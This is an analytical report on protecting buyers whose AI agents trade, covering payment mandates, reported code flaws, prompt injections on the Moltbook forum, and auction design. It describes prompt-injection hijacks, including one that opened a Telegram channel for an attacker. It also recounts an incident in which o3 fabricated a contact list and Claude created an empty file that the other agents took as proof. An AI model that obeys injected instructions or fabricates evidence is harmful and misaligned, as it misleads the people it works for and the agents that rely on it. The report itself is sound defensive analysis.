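| The seller's deposit goes to deceived buyers | They recover some or all of their loss if they complain |
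| The platform lowers the seller's search ranking | Fewer of them meet the seller |
| The platform fines the seller and keeps the money | They go on losing money |

When a control is optional, agents need to understand it because they can decline it, as with Ng and Shen's mediator or the warrants in Lei and colleagues' market. Even a strategy-proof auction protects only an agent that bids its true value.

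The controls at the top of the table require the platform to know more. Although a tool can measure a battery, none can verify every claim a merchant might invent, such as that a cream is gentle on the skin. CARP needs only complaints, but without SPARC its penalty hardly changed what the merchants wrote.

A penalty can also work through people. A seller who finds $200 missing from his account may rewrite his agent's instructions or switch to another agent, even if the agent noticed nothing. This takes longer than an agent's own response would, and the agent may deceive many buyers in the meantime.

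Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose using the record of sanctions and recoveries as a training signal, so that a model becomes less likely to repeat conduct that led to a fine. They have not tested this, but it might help with an agent that does not reason about penalties, because training changes the agent's behavior directly. However, a seller who still profits from lying after paying the fines would have no reason to choose an agent trained this way.

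## What do identity checks and payment limits leave unprotected?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets payment systems refuse a purchase when an AI agent exceeds the limits its principal has set. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to the payments firm Eco, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, are now developing it further. AP2 only produces signed evidence that a person approved a purchase, and a card network, bank or cryptocurrency system makes the payment.

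AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, therefore requires ordinary code to perform every check, even at a company that uses an agent for the rest of the work.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a buyer wants a used laptop for up to $500 and lets her agent complete the purchase while she is at work. The agent first looks for a seller. AP2 leaves product catalogues and the conversation with the seller to other protocols, so at this step the buyer depends on her agent's judgement and whatever protection the marketplace provides.

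The agent then needs to know who the seller is. Under AP2, the buyer can restrict purchases to a list of named merchants. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is meant for agents that have no such list and no earlier dealings with the seller. Its three public registries record who an agent is, what its clients say about it, and whether independent validators have checked its work (Singh, 2026). *SoK*, a review of security in agentic commerce, reports that the standard was still a draft with limited deployment in early 2026 (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

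A registry entry is limited evidence of who controls an agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes each entry a transferable token, so an owner could sell one, presumably with its good ratings attached. An entry also doesn't show how many other agents the same person controls, which is the problem behind false-name bidding.

The buyer's agent then drafts two documents for her to authorise, which AP2 calls mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and by what means. The buyer reads both on a screen that runs on ordinary code and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Her approval creates a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify. Because she will be away, she signs open mandates, which set limits instead of describing one exact order. They name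 her agent's key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without that key.

The agent drafts the limits that the buyer signs. If it has misunderstood her or obeyed an injected instruction, it might propose a limit of $900, and she would have to notice the error before signing.

Once the agent has chosen a laptop, the seller signs the order, and the agent signs closed mandates for that exact order. The seller then checks the order against the limits in the checkout mandate. The credential provider, which holds the buyer's card details, checks the amount and payee against the limits in the payment mandate before it releases a payment code. This division protects the buyer's privacy because the credential provider doesn't need to know what she bought. But it leaves the seller, which profits from the sale, as the only party checking the order against her wishes.

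The seller's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this order, and the payment goes through. For small online purchases, such as a single request for data, an agent might pay through x402 instead. Mao and colleagues explain that Coinbase started this protocol, which uses the little-known web status code 402, "payment required". A server answers the agent's request with this code and payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request. In early 2026, x402 had early adopters but was not yet standardised.

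The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt. In a dispute, an investigator can use the receipts and mandates to establish what the buyer approved and what each party saw. AP2 leaves others to decide who bears the loss.

### A bad purchase that passes every check

Suppose the buyer's agent pays $480 for a laptop because the seller's agent said its battery was new. The battery is worn, and the laptop is worth only $300 to the buyer, so she loses $180.

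| Check | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer sign the limits, and does this agent hold the key they name? | Seller and credential provider | Yes |
| Is this laptop among the items she allowed? | Seller | Yes |
| Is the seller on her list? | Seller and credential provider | Yes |
| Is the price within her limit? | Credential provider | Yes, $480 is below $500 |
| Does the payment belong to this order? | Seller's payment processor | Yes |
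| Do the receipts match the mandates? | Investigator, if there is a dispute | Yes |

The seller's signature proves he made the offer, but the offer can still be false. AP2's standard limits identify an item by a code and a title, with no field for a battery's condition. The spending limit can't help either, because the credential provider can't tell whether the $480 is for a laptop worth $300 or one worth $600. A limit of $300 would have blocked both purchases. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, argues for this reason that a threat model must cover the unsigned context behind a signed mandate. Here, that context includes the seller's claim about the battery.

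The records may help the buyer afterwards. If the signed order lists the battery as new, she has proof of what the seller claimed. But AP2 does not prescribe the contents of an order, so a seller can make the claim in conversation and leave it out of the order. A marketplace could prevent this by requiring every signed order to include the item's condition.

If the seller had described the laptop accurately and the agent had bargained badly, the records would count against the buyer, because they would show that she authorised her agent to spend up to $500 and that it did so.

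### Flaws in the code that does the checking

Even a limit that would stop a bad purchase works only if the software enforces it. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) reported 33 security flaws in three systems. Fourteen were in AP2's reference implementation, the sample code that developers can build on. Another 11 were in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and their payments, and 8 were in uAgents, Fetch.ai's framework for building agents that find one another through a central directory.

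Louck calls these flaws structural, meaning that an attacker can exploit them whatever model the agent runs on. The table groups them by cause.

| Weakness in the system | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| It accepts directory or marketplace data without checking that the data are genuine | 3 |
| It takes a payment address or a user's identity from an unverified source | 3 |
| It exposes secret keys or passwords, for instance in activity logs | 4 |
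| It checks a payment or a record and acts on it in two separate steps | 9 |
| It does not enforce what a caller is allowed to do | 13 |
| Three of the CoralOS flaws combined into one attack | 1 |

CoralOS shows why a more skilful agent would not help against such flaws. When it hired an agent on another server, it asked that server for the payment address and did not check who owned the address. Even if a buyer's agent chose the right service at a fair price, the money could still go to a thief. By contrast, the success rate of an attack that hid instructions in a marketplace listing ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model.

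An agent can exceed its spending limit if the system checks the budget and deducts the payment in separate steps. Suppose an agent has a budget of $100 and sends three requests to spend $60 at the same moment. If the system checks all three before it deducts anything, all three pass and the agent spends $180. In Louck's test of this kind of flaw, two copies of a program running side by side paid out twice on the same payment code in 30% to 57% of trials, and every time when an attacker synchronised them. A single copy never paid out twice. When Louck added a filter that checked and deducted in one step, it approved only one of three simultaneous requests to spend 60 units from a budget of 100.

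AP2's rules leave a similar gap. They forbid an agent from using an open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Payment firms may refuse a second order but do not have to. A hijacked agent might therefore approve three $480 orders, and if no payment firm refused, the buyer would pay $1,440 despite a $500 limit. Relying on the agent here is odd, since AP2 treats it as a potential attacker everywhere else.

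Louck's results show that such flaws exist, but not how much money they put at risk. The paper is a single-author preprint. Louck tested only one of the 14 AP2 flaws on a running system and identified the other 13 by reading the code. The reported 100% success rate follows largely from the definition of a structural flaw, which requires only that some way of carrying out the attack always works. No real money moved in any of the tests. Google's reward programme for open-source bugs declined the AP2 reports, and the other two developers had not responded when the paper came out in July 2026.

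Firms that write their own code may avoid some of these flaws. Three of the AP2 flaws occur only in the Python version of the code, eight occur in both the Python and Go versions, and Louck attributes the remaining three to the protocol itself. One of those three is a failure to enforce limits on who may receive a payment. But AP2's documentation requires the payee to be on the buyer's list if the mandate contains one, so this flaw may lie in the code instead.

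Louck's filter sits between agents and the services they use. Among the flaws within its reach, it blocked attacks from four of the five basic causes but could only warn about exposed secrets. In a separate test, it let through all 10,000 harmless requests. But 14 of the 33 flaws were outside its reach, including six in the AP2 code. Some of its checks also need directories to sign their data. Louck found and fixed four flaws in the filter and recommends an independent review before deployment.

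### Five layers of defence

Mao and colleagues cover a wider range of threats. They reviewed 142 papers, protocol documents, industry reports and other sources, and sorted the threats into five groups: corruption of the agent's reasoning, payments beyond its authority, abuse of trust between agents, market manipulation, and evasion of financial regulation.

Mao and colleagues trace 12 paths by which an attack on one part of a system causes damage in another. In one, a tool gives the agent a false price and the agent makes a bad decision. In another, the agent decides correctly, but a tool then changes the payment details. Comparing several sources can expose a false price but doesn't prevent an altered payment, so the two paths need different defences. Mao and colleagues consider both urgent, along with injected instructions and compromised software components. Some other paths are more speculative,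 such as a hidden flaw in a model that defeats its spending checks.

The paper's defence has five layers. The paper does not assign the layers to the agent or the platform, so the last column below is an interpretation based on where each control would have to operate.

| Layer | What it does | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and tool hygiene | Cleans incoming text, labels messages from other agents and checks where tools come from | Agent |
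| Verified execution context | Checks that each action fits the task, the counterparty and the permitted sequence of steps | Agent, in software outside the model |
| Payment authorisation and custody | Keeps secret keys away from the model and enforces spending limits | Mostly platform |
| Inter-agent trust | Verifies identities, selects the evaluators who release escrow and looks for collusion | Platform |
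| Market and compliance monitoring | Halts abnormal trading, tracks accumulated losses and keeps audit records | Platform |

AP2 belongs mainly to the third layer. Mao and colleagues also place ERC-8004 there and say it provides spending limits, but according to its text, the standard does not cover payments. A firm that adopted ERC-8004 would need another system to limit spending.

None of the five layers checks whether $480 is a fair price. Mao and colleagues do list the danger that a counterpart can exploit a language model's susceptibility to persuasion or to an extreme opening offer. Their layers would catch the resulting losses only if they grew large enough for the fifth layer's monitoring to detect. They conclude that no existing protocol covers all five groups of threats.

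### Is it enough to cap the loss?

AP2's designers acknowledge that an injected instruction may lead an agent to choose a bad product, but they argue that the limits still bound the worst case. This argument is strong when applied to a single purchase. The buyer can set the limit at an amount she can afford to lose, without knowing how good her agent is or whether someone has invented a new attack. If she sets it at $500 and the software enforces it, she can lose at most $500, even if the seller sends nothing.

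The argument is weaker for an agent that buys things regularly, because the limit must be high enough for the agent to do its job. Suppose a household gives its agent a budget of $1,000 a month. An attacker who hijacks the agent can take at most $1,000 in a month. If nobody hijacks the agent but it wastes a fifth of what it spends by bargaining badly, the household loses $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, without exceeding the limit. (The weaker model in Anthropic's Project Deal overpaid by a similar share.) Halving the budget would halve the loss, but only because the agent would buy half as much.

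Small losses to buyers can also add up to a large gain for a seller. Overcharging 50,000 buyers by $3 each brings in an extra $150,000, and few of those buyers would bother to complain. There would then be few complaints on which to base a penalty such as CARP.

Mao and colleagues say that the most damaging attacks are often cumulative, such as repeated exploitation in negotiation. They base this on both real incidents and invented scenarios and don't compare the sums lost, so the claim is plausible but unmeasured. They also list monitoring over days or weeks as an unsolved problem.

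AP2's privacy rules make such monitoring harder for the payment system. The credential provider sees what the buyer paid and to whom, but not necessarily what she received in return. Each seller sees only his own sales. The buyer's agent has the orders and payments for all her purchases, so it, or the company that supplies it, can most easily notice that she keeps overpaying. An agent that bargains badly may also be bad at recognizing overpayment, but a simple program could compare its past orders with market prices.

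A better limit could prevent some of these losses. AP2 lets developers define new types of limit if they specify how to evaluate them. For example, a limit could bar the agent from paying more than 10% above a published reference price. If laptops of this model with worn batteries usually sell for $300, the agent could pay at most $330, and the system would block the $480 purchase. But if the seller falsely listed the battery as new, the system would look up the price of a laptop with a new battery. If that price were $450, the limit would rise to $495, and the purchase would go through.

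## What happens where no single operator sets the rules?

A spending limit protects the buyer even when her agent moves from one marketplace to another, because her payment provider checks every purchase. Most other platform-level controls work only within the platform. Suppose a marketplace bans a seller for lying about a laptop's battery. The ban protects buyers only if the sale happens inside the marketplace, the seller can't return under a new name, the operator can find out what he promised and delivered, and the operator has the power to keep him out. All four conditions are harder to meet in an open ecosystem.

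### What a ban depends on

A seller can escape the marketplace's rules by taking the sale elsewhere. The seller's agent might offer $20 off if the buyer's agent continues on a messaging app and pays there. The buyer saves $20 but loses the marketplace's escrow, its complaints procedure and its record of what the seller promised. An attacker can also force an agent onto another channel. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs on an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. A prompt injection made the agent set up a new chat channel on Telegram, where it accepted messages from the attacker's bot.

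A ban also works only if a new account is expensive. In the laptop sale, a lie earns the seller $150 more than honesty. If a new account costs $5, he can lie, lose the account and start again with a gain of $145. A larger fine makes no difference if he can abandon the account instead of paying. He has something to lose only if the marketplace already holds his money, as with escrow, or if his good record took time to earn. Buyers can make a good record valuable by paying newcomers less, but then honest newcomers earn less too.

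Agents' behavior is harder to observe when the two agents belong to different firms. Each firm logs its own agent's actions, and an investigator may be unable to combine the two logs. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log in which each firm signs its own entries. The signature stops a firm from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

A marketplace that closes an account can't stop other marketplaces from admitting the same agent. They could all agree to check a shared credential, but withdrawing one is difficult. Reid and colleagues explain that without a central provider, no one can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

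### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes it as modelled on Reddit, with thousands of small boards where agents post, comment and vote. Its operator could remove posts and accounts, but many of the agents ran on their owners' computers, with access to email and files, and the operator had no control over what they did there.

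OpenClaw agents returned to Moltbook automatically. According to Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an owner signed up by adding a task to a file that the agent checks at set intervals, typically every 30 minutes to four hours. The task was to fetch the latest posts and respond. Each visit therefore exposed the agent, which might hold its owner's passwords, to text from strangers.

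Moltbook's security was poor. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, Tran (2026) recounts that Wiz, a cloud security firm, found it could reach about 1.5 million access tokens in the site's database. A token is a secret code that an agent uses to prove who it is, so anyone holding one could post as that agent or change its earlier posts. The database also exposed private messages and the email addresses of almost 35,000 owners. According to Reid and colleagues, the site let people edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could make a post hostile after someone had checked it.

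The same data showed that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. A reputation system that counted each account as a separate person would have been easy to manipulate.

Moltbook later patched the database, and in early February it began requiring agents to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to control who can post. 10a Labs notes that a person can solve the test by hand or with a language model, then post automatically through an agent's account. The changes made accounts harder to steal but did not establish who controlled them. At the end of February the site was still running, with more than 1.5 million agents.

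### What the posts contained

10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that some 39,500 accounts had published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model sorted them into categories.

| Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Manipulative, such as false authority or urgency | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as harassment | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams or theft of passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |
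| Harmful, but with no type assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

The study reports that 18.28% of posts were harmful. Most of these were in the manipulative category, which is the least reliable. When experts checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the model's labels most often in this category, and 10a Labs acknowledges that the category may be too broad.

The figure for malicious posts is more reliable because a security expert reviewed them. One post offered free use of Claude Opus 4.5 through an outside server, whose owner could have read everything the agent sent. Another, presented as a guide to registering as a citizen, installed software that stole access keys. But not all the malicious posts were attacks on agents. The second-largest group, about 5% of them, falsely predicted that civilisation would collapse.

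A few accounts produced much of the abuse. On 31 January, before the CAPTCHA existed, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 spam posts, about 3% of all posts in the study. They published 4,999 of these within one minute. Some of the spam contained fake system instructions for agents to vote for posts or follow accounts. In a separate assessment of the site's first 72 hours, Riegler and Gautam found 506 attempted prompt injections, and Tran reports that most came from one actor.

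Operators can reduce abuse most easily when it is this concentrated. A limit of one post per minute would have stopped an account from publishing thousands at once. The spammer could have spread the posts over many accounts, but only if accounts were easy to get, so the limit would work best alongside identity checks.

### How much harm did the posts do?

10a Labs measured what agents could have read, not what they did afterwards. An agent that read 50 randomly chosen posts a day would see about five malicious ones a week. Even if all five were prompt injections, the harm would depend on how often the agent obeyed them. If it obeyed one in 500, the rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests, it would do so about once every two years. At one in ten, it would obey once every two weeks. The posts on Moltbook were probably cruder than the attacks in those tests, but many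 of the agents probably ran on weaker models.

The security firms warn of more than these measurements show. Irregular compares the agents to an opt-in botnet. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls, and here the owners have connected their machines voluntarily. Irregular also warns that an agent could copy a hostile post into its file of recurring tasks, which OpenClaw agents can edit. The agent would then treat the attacker's instruction as its owner's and keep carrying it out, even if Moltbook deleted the post and banned its author. Irregular gives no count of cases where this happened.

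The evidence establishes that outsiders could reach the tokens and private data, that spam flooded the site, and that people tried to hijack agents. The number of agents they hijacked is unknown.

### People behind the agents

It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents themselves. Owners wrote files that set each agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and could post directly from its account. 10a Labs cites *The Moltbook Illusion* (N. Li, 2026), which estimates that people may have influenced a majority of active accounts. Irregular describes the agents' parody religion, Crustafarianism, as spontaneous, but Li attributes the religions and the hostility towards humans on the site to people directing the agents.

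Whether a person or an agent wrote a hostile post matters for penalties, but hardly matters to the agent reading it, because the instruction is equally dangerous. If a person is using 88 accounts to run a scam, linking the accounts to him lets the operator ban them together and perhaps fine him. If an agent has started misleading others without its owner's knowledge, the owner first needs to find out.

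Reid and colleagues describe a clearer case of agents misleading one another unprompted. AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In 2025, four of its agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four spent days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

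Nobody gained from the false claim, so a fine would not have deterred it. The organisers banned o3 after months of similar fabrications. They could do so because they ran the whole environment and knew which agent was which.

### Controls within and across organisations

Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026 without committing to any policy. The report sorts settings by the minimum shared governance that two interacting agents can count on: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept common rules by mutual agreement or by joining a platform, or the agents have no common authority. The table gives some of the controls that Reid and colleagues list for each setting.

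| Task | One organisation | Several organisations with common rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish who did what | Log every step and give each running agent its own identity | Share an identity system and a signed log | Use voluntary credentials, which many agents lack |
| Limit what agents can do | Narrow the permissions at each delegation; shut down helper agents with their parent | Require human approval for large deals; allow time to cancel | Give the agent few tools; cap its spending and rate of actions |
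| Watch for problems | Set a maximum workload for human reviewers | Monitor all participants; pause trading when behaviour looks dangerous | Watch one's own agents and share reports of incidents |
| Test the system | Run all the agents together in a closed environment | Require joint tests | Have testers play a hostile counterpart |
| Prevent exploitation | Not a main concern, since the agents share a principal | Set standards of conduct; provide arbitration, reputations and enforceable contracts | Treat every counterpart as a possible attacker |

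Mistakes become harder to reverse once a second organisation is involved. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation the company corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. If both agents had belonged to the company, it could have reversed the transaction. Instead, it has to use the marketplace's dispute process, which may take much longer than the purchase did. A second check just before payment would have prevented the error, and a cancellation period would have made it easy to fix.

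Shared rules can also prevent disputes in which nobody is dishonest. In another of their examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, while the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. The firms have to agree in advance on what the fields in a message mean, because a fixed format only ensures that both agents use the same fields.

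An organisation may be in the third column without realising it. A company that builds a chatbot for human customers governs every agent in its system until a customer sends their own. The company is then dealing with an agent it did not test and whose owner it may not be able to identify.

The report describes which controls exist and who can apply them, but it does not measure how much most of them help. For settings where no single operator sets the rules, Reid and colleagues describe two options. An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools, which makes it safer but less useful. Or it can let the agent act more freely and join voluntary systems for identity and reputation, most of which are still immature.

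### Building a boundary on purpose

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a September 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes designing the missing boundary instead of waiting for one to appear. It classifies agent economies by whether they arise spontaneously or by design, and by their permeability, which is how easily their effects pass into the human economy. In a highly permeable economy, agents trade real goods for real money, so a crash among the agents can cost people their savings. An impermeable economy is sealed off, for instance because its currency can't be exchanged for money. The paper predicts that, without intervention, a large and highly permeable economy will emerge spontaneously.

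In a completely sealed economy, the laptop buyer's agent could bargain with play money but couldn't buy her a laptop. A practical design therefore needs controlled links to the real economy. A marketplace might let agents negotiate freely but check their agreements before making them binding. If a faulty signal made thousands of agents bid absurd prices, the operator could cancel the bids before anyone paid. These checks would delay purchases, which matters to a buyer who needs the laptop today.

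*Distributional AGI Safety*, from December 2025, uses such economies as part of a layered defence. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The paper's concern is that this level of ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. Safety tests on each agent would then miss it. The proposal has four layers:

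- Market design covers the boundary itself, along with identities, reputations, incentives and circuit breakers, which halt activity when it passes a set threshold.
- Baseline agent safety sets requirements for each agent, such as resisting hostile instructions and stopping when told to.
- Monitoring and oversight look for dangerous patterns across the whole network. One method maps which agents influence which others, to find groups that are gaining unusual abilities together.
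- Regulation assigns legal responsibility and sets standards that market operators can't impose on their own.

The proposal's second layer relies on both the platform and the agent. If a market requires its agents to resist prompt injection, the defence is inside the agent, but the market's operator decides which agents meet the standard. This works only if the operator can refuse entry to agents that don't.

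The proposal is hard to apply to an open ecosystem mainly because no single operator sets the rules. A platform that sits between all the participants can map their influence on one another. Reid and colleagues point out that no platform can do this on the open internet, and that nobody is responsible for monitoring. They also note that the broader institutions DeepMind's researchers suggest, such as "mission economies" that direct agents towards shared goals, have not operated at scale. Both DeepMind papers are conceptual, so neither shows how well a boundary would hold once agents could profit from getting around it.

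### Shared infrastructure or self-defence?

Reid and colleagues argue for building shared infrastructure early, because doing so is cheaper while an ecosystem is forming and may be impossible once many agents depend on other arrangements. Their model is Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. It made certificates nearly universal by automating the process and charging nothing. Reid and colleagues say the technical standards for agent credentials are already mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists. A commercial platform has little reason to issue credentials to agents it doesn't control, so they suggest that a standards body might do it with government funding, though none has taken on the task.

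Moltbook gives this argument mixed support. The site gained more than a million accounts before it had basic identity checks, and its worst spam came in the first days. But its operator patched the database and added a test within weeks, so late repairs are possible when one party controls the system. They are likely to be much harder when hundreds of independent services have to change.

A credential, like a signature under AP2, would identify a seller without showing that his claims are true. Its main benefit would be to make his record harder to escape. Reid and colleagues report that language models give too much weight to praise when they pass on one another's opinions of a counterpart, so a reputation system for agents would have to encourage complaints to keep its records accurate. Shared infrastructure can also spread an attack. If thousands of agents use the same public price-comparison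 tool, anyone who corrupts it can reach all of them. Agents increasingly write such tools themselves. In a study of tools published for agents, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

The argument for having agents defend themselves is that they already meet strangers, and no voluntary system will cover every stranger. But the evidence that agents can judge strangers well is weak. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent people. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding one persuasive adversary to a group of debating agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

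Self-defence can also rely on fixed restrictions instead of the agent's judgement. Irregular recommends running an agent in an isolated environment, installing only tools signed by their developers, and giving each tool a list of permitted actions. A weather tool, for instance, might be allowed to contact only one weather service and not to write files. Like a spending limit, these restrictions hold even when a hostile post has persuaded the agent, but Irregular concedes that isolation does little if the agent still holds powerful credentials.

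An owner can also combine the two approaches by letting her agent trade only with counterparts that have credentials. This protects her before everyone has joined the system and gives sellers a reason to join, but it narrows her choice. Suppose ten sellers offer the same laptop at prices equally likely to fall anywhere between $400 and $500, and only two have credentials. The lowest of all ten prices averages $409, and the lower of the two credentialed sellers' prices averages $433, so the restriction costs her about $24. If a dishonest sale would cost her $200, the restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more than about one such sale in every eight purchases. If five sellers had credentials, their lowest price would average $417, and the restriction would need to prevent only about one in 26.

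## Can a platform be trusted to protect an agent's principal?

An owner who lets her agent trade only with credentialed sellers depends on whoever runs the market and checks the credentials. In the laptop example so far, that operator's only aim has been to protect buyers. A real operator also earns money from the sales it polices, and it can sometimes earn more when buyers get worse deals.

Suppose the marketplace takes a 10% commission. It earns $45 on an honest sale at $450 and $60 on a sale at $600 with a false claim about the battery, so the operator gains $15 by overlooking the lie. But it loses $45 for every later $450 purchase that the deceived buyer makes elsewhere, so stopping the lie is worthwhile if the chance of losing one such purchase is above one in three. The operator therefore has a good reason to fight fraud that buyers notice, but much less reason to prevent losses they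 don't. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the people with the weaker agent hardly noticed their losses.

Advertising creates another conflict. Agents tend to accept the first offer they receive, so a marketplace could sell the first position to the highest-paying seller instead of correcting the bias.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) add in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that platforms favour their own products and collect data that help them influence what people buy. A buyer who shops through the marketplace's own agent reveals her $650 limit to the operator, and that information is useful to anyone setting a price. Some rules serve both the platform and its buyers. eBay blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as obstructing trade outside the platform. Such a rule protects a marketplace's commission, but it also keeps buyers where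 the marketplace can handle their complaints.

### An invented bid

An operator can cheat even under rules that make it safe to bid honestly against other bidders. In the earlier second-price auction, the buyer's agent bids $100 and its best rival bids $80. If the operator, which sees both bids, invents a third bid of $99, the agent still wins but pays $99 instead of $80. At a 10% commission, the operator's income rises from $8 to $9.90. The agent can't detect the fraud because a real rival bid of $99 would have produced the same result.

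If the agent knew the operator always did this, it would have to bid as if the auction were first-price. Distrust of the operator therefore brings back the strategic problem the second-price rule was meant to remove.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) asked which auction rules give an operator no reason to cheat. In their model, the operator communicates with each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder detects it. An auction is credible if the operator still does best by following the rules. They analysed auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and charge only the winner, where bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

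No auction of this kind is static (each bidder submits one sealed bid), strategy-proof and credible all at once. For any two of these properties, only one format has both, and it is a familiar one.

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a sealed auction, bidding honestly can be a dominant strategy only if the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. A price that maximises revenue must then depend on the other bids, which the winner can't see and the operator can invent. A first-price auction avoids this problem because the winner pays its own bid, so the operator has nothing to misreport. But the agent has to work out how far below its value to bid.

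An ascending auction, by contrast, hides the agent's limit from the operator. Suppose the operator thinks each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $120. The rival leaves at $80, and the buyer's agent is still bidding. The operator could pretend that another bidder remains and let the price rise to $99. But it knows only that the agent's value is between $80 and $120, so the probability that the agent would still be bidding at $99 is 21/40. The fake bidder would bring in about $52 on average, compared with a certain $80. Even raising the price only to $81 would bring in slightly less than $79 on average. In the sealed auction, inventing the $99 bid carried no risk because the agent had already revealed its value of $100.

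The ascending auction also needs a well-chosen minimum price, which is $60 in this example. Without a minimum, a rival might leave at $20, and the operator would gain by inventing a bidder who stays until $60. The agent would pay $60 six times in ten, for an average payment of $36.

This concern affects real markets, including online advertising. According to *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), a desire for transparency led major ad exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions. Ad auctions take milliseconds, which leaves little time for an auction in which the price rises gradually.

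The same paper proposes a way around the trilemma. Each bidder first submits a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the bid without revealing it, and the bidders reveal their bids in a second round. The operator then has to choose any fake bid before it learns that the agent bid $100. The scheme also needs a penalty for unrevealed bids, since the operator could otherwise submit many fake bids and reveal only the most profitable one. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), which examines auctions where buyers can send messages that all participants see, points out that this two-round auction is credible only if extremely high valuations are rare enough.

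*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that even in a first-price auction, a seller with private information can profit by manipulating the timing and the minimum price. Of the standard formats, only the ascending auction remains both credible and revenue-maximising. It suits AI agents because software can bid over many rounds and an agent needs little skill to see that honest bidding is safe. But it doesn't stop an operator from hiding a better item or promoting its own.

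### An agent that works only for the buyer

Kapoor and colleagues want agents to work for users rather than platform companies. They distinguish platform agents, which companies such as Amazon and Google would control and design around their own interests, from agent advocates, which would serve only the user.

Kapoor and colleagues begin with today's platforms, which earn money as go-betweens for buyers and sellers. Shoppers can still get around them to some extent, for example by researching a product elsewhere or contacting the seller directly. A shopper who leaves this to a platform's agent stops checking for herself, so the company can steer her without her seeing the alternatives. After years of dealing with her, the agent also knows her so well that switching to another would mean worse service. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm unless someone intervenes,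 because platforms already have the users, the data and large investments to recover.

An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare marketplaces, watch for predatory conduct and move the user's business elsewhere. In the commission example, the operator would then be more likely to lose future sales by tolerating overcharging, even if the buyer herself would never have noticed it.

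The proposal has three parts:

- Governments would provide affordable computing power and support capable models that platforms do not own. Kapoor and colleagues favour models that anyone can download, since a company can't later withdraw them.
- Developers and standards bodies would create shared credentials, communication protocols and clearinghouses. A clearinghouse is an independent service that handles transactions between agents, looks for fraud, collusion and prompt injection, and offers redress.
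- Competition regulators would stop platforms from blocking agents on the pages that people use. They might also require platforms to offer authorised agents a direct software connection.

The clearinghouse is a platform-level control, so the proposal partly moves such controls to a different operator. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that clearinghouses would turn into new platforms, because each would perform only one function. Having one function would remove a clearinghouse's incentive to promote its own products, but it would still gain from higher prices if it charged a percentage of each sale.

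One objection to advocate agents is that they may cost users more than they save. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that agents are expensive to operate and that capable ones probably won't run on personal devices for some time. In Project Deal, buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less per item. At that rate, an advocate that cost $3 per purchase would leave its user worse off than the platform's free agent would. The savings might be much larger on a car than on a used book. A supplier could also offer the advocate for free and make money through advertising or commissions, but it would then have the same conflict of interest as a platform.

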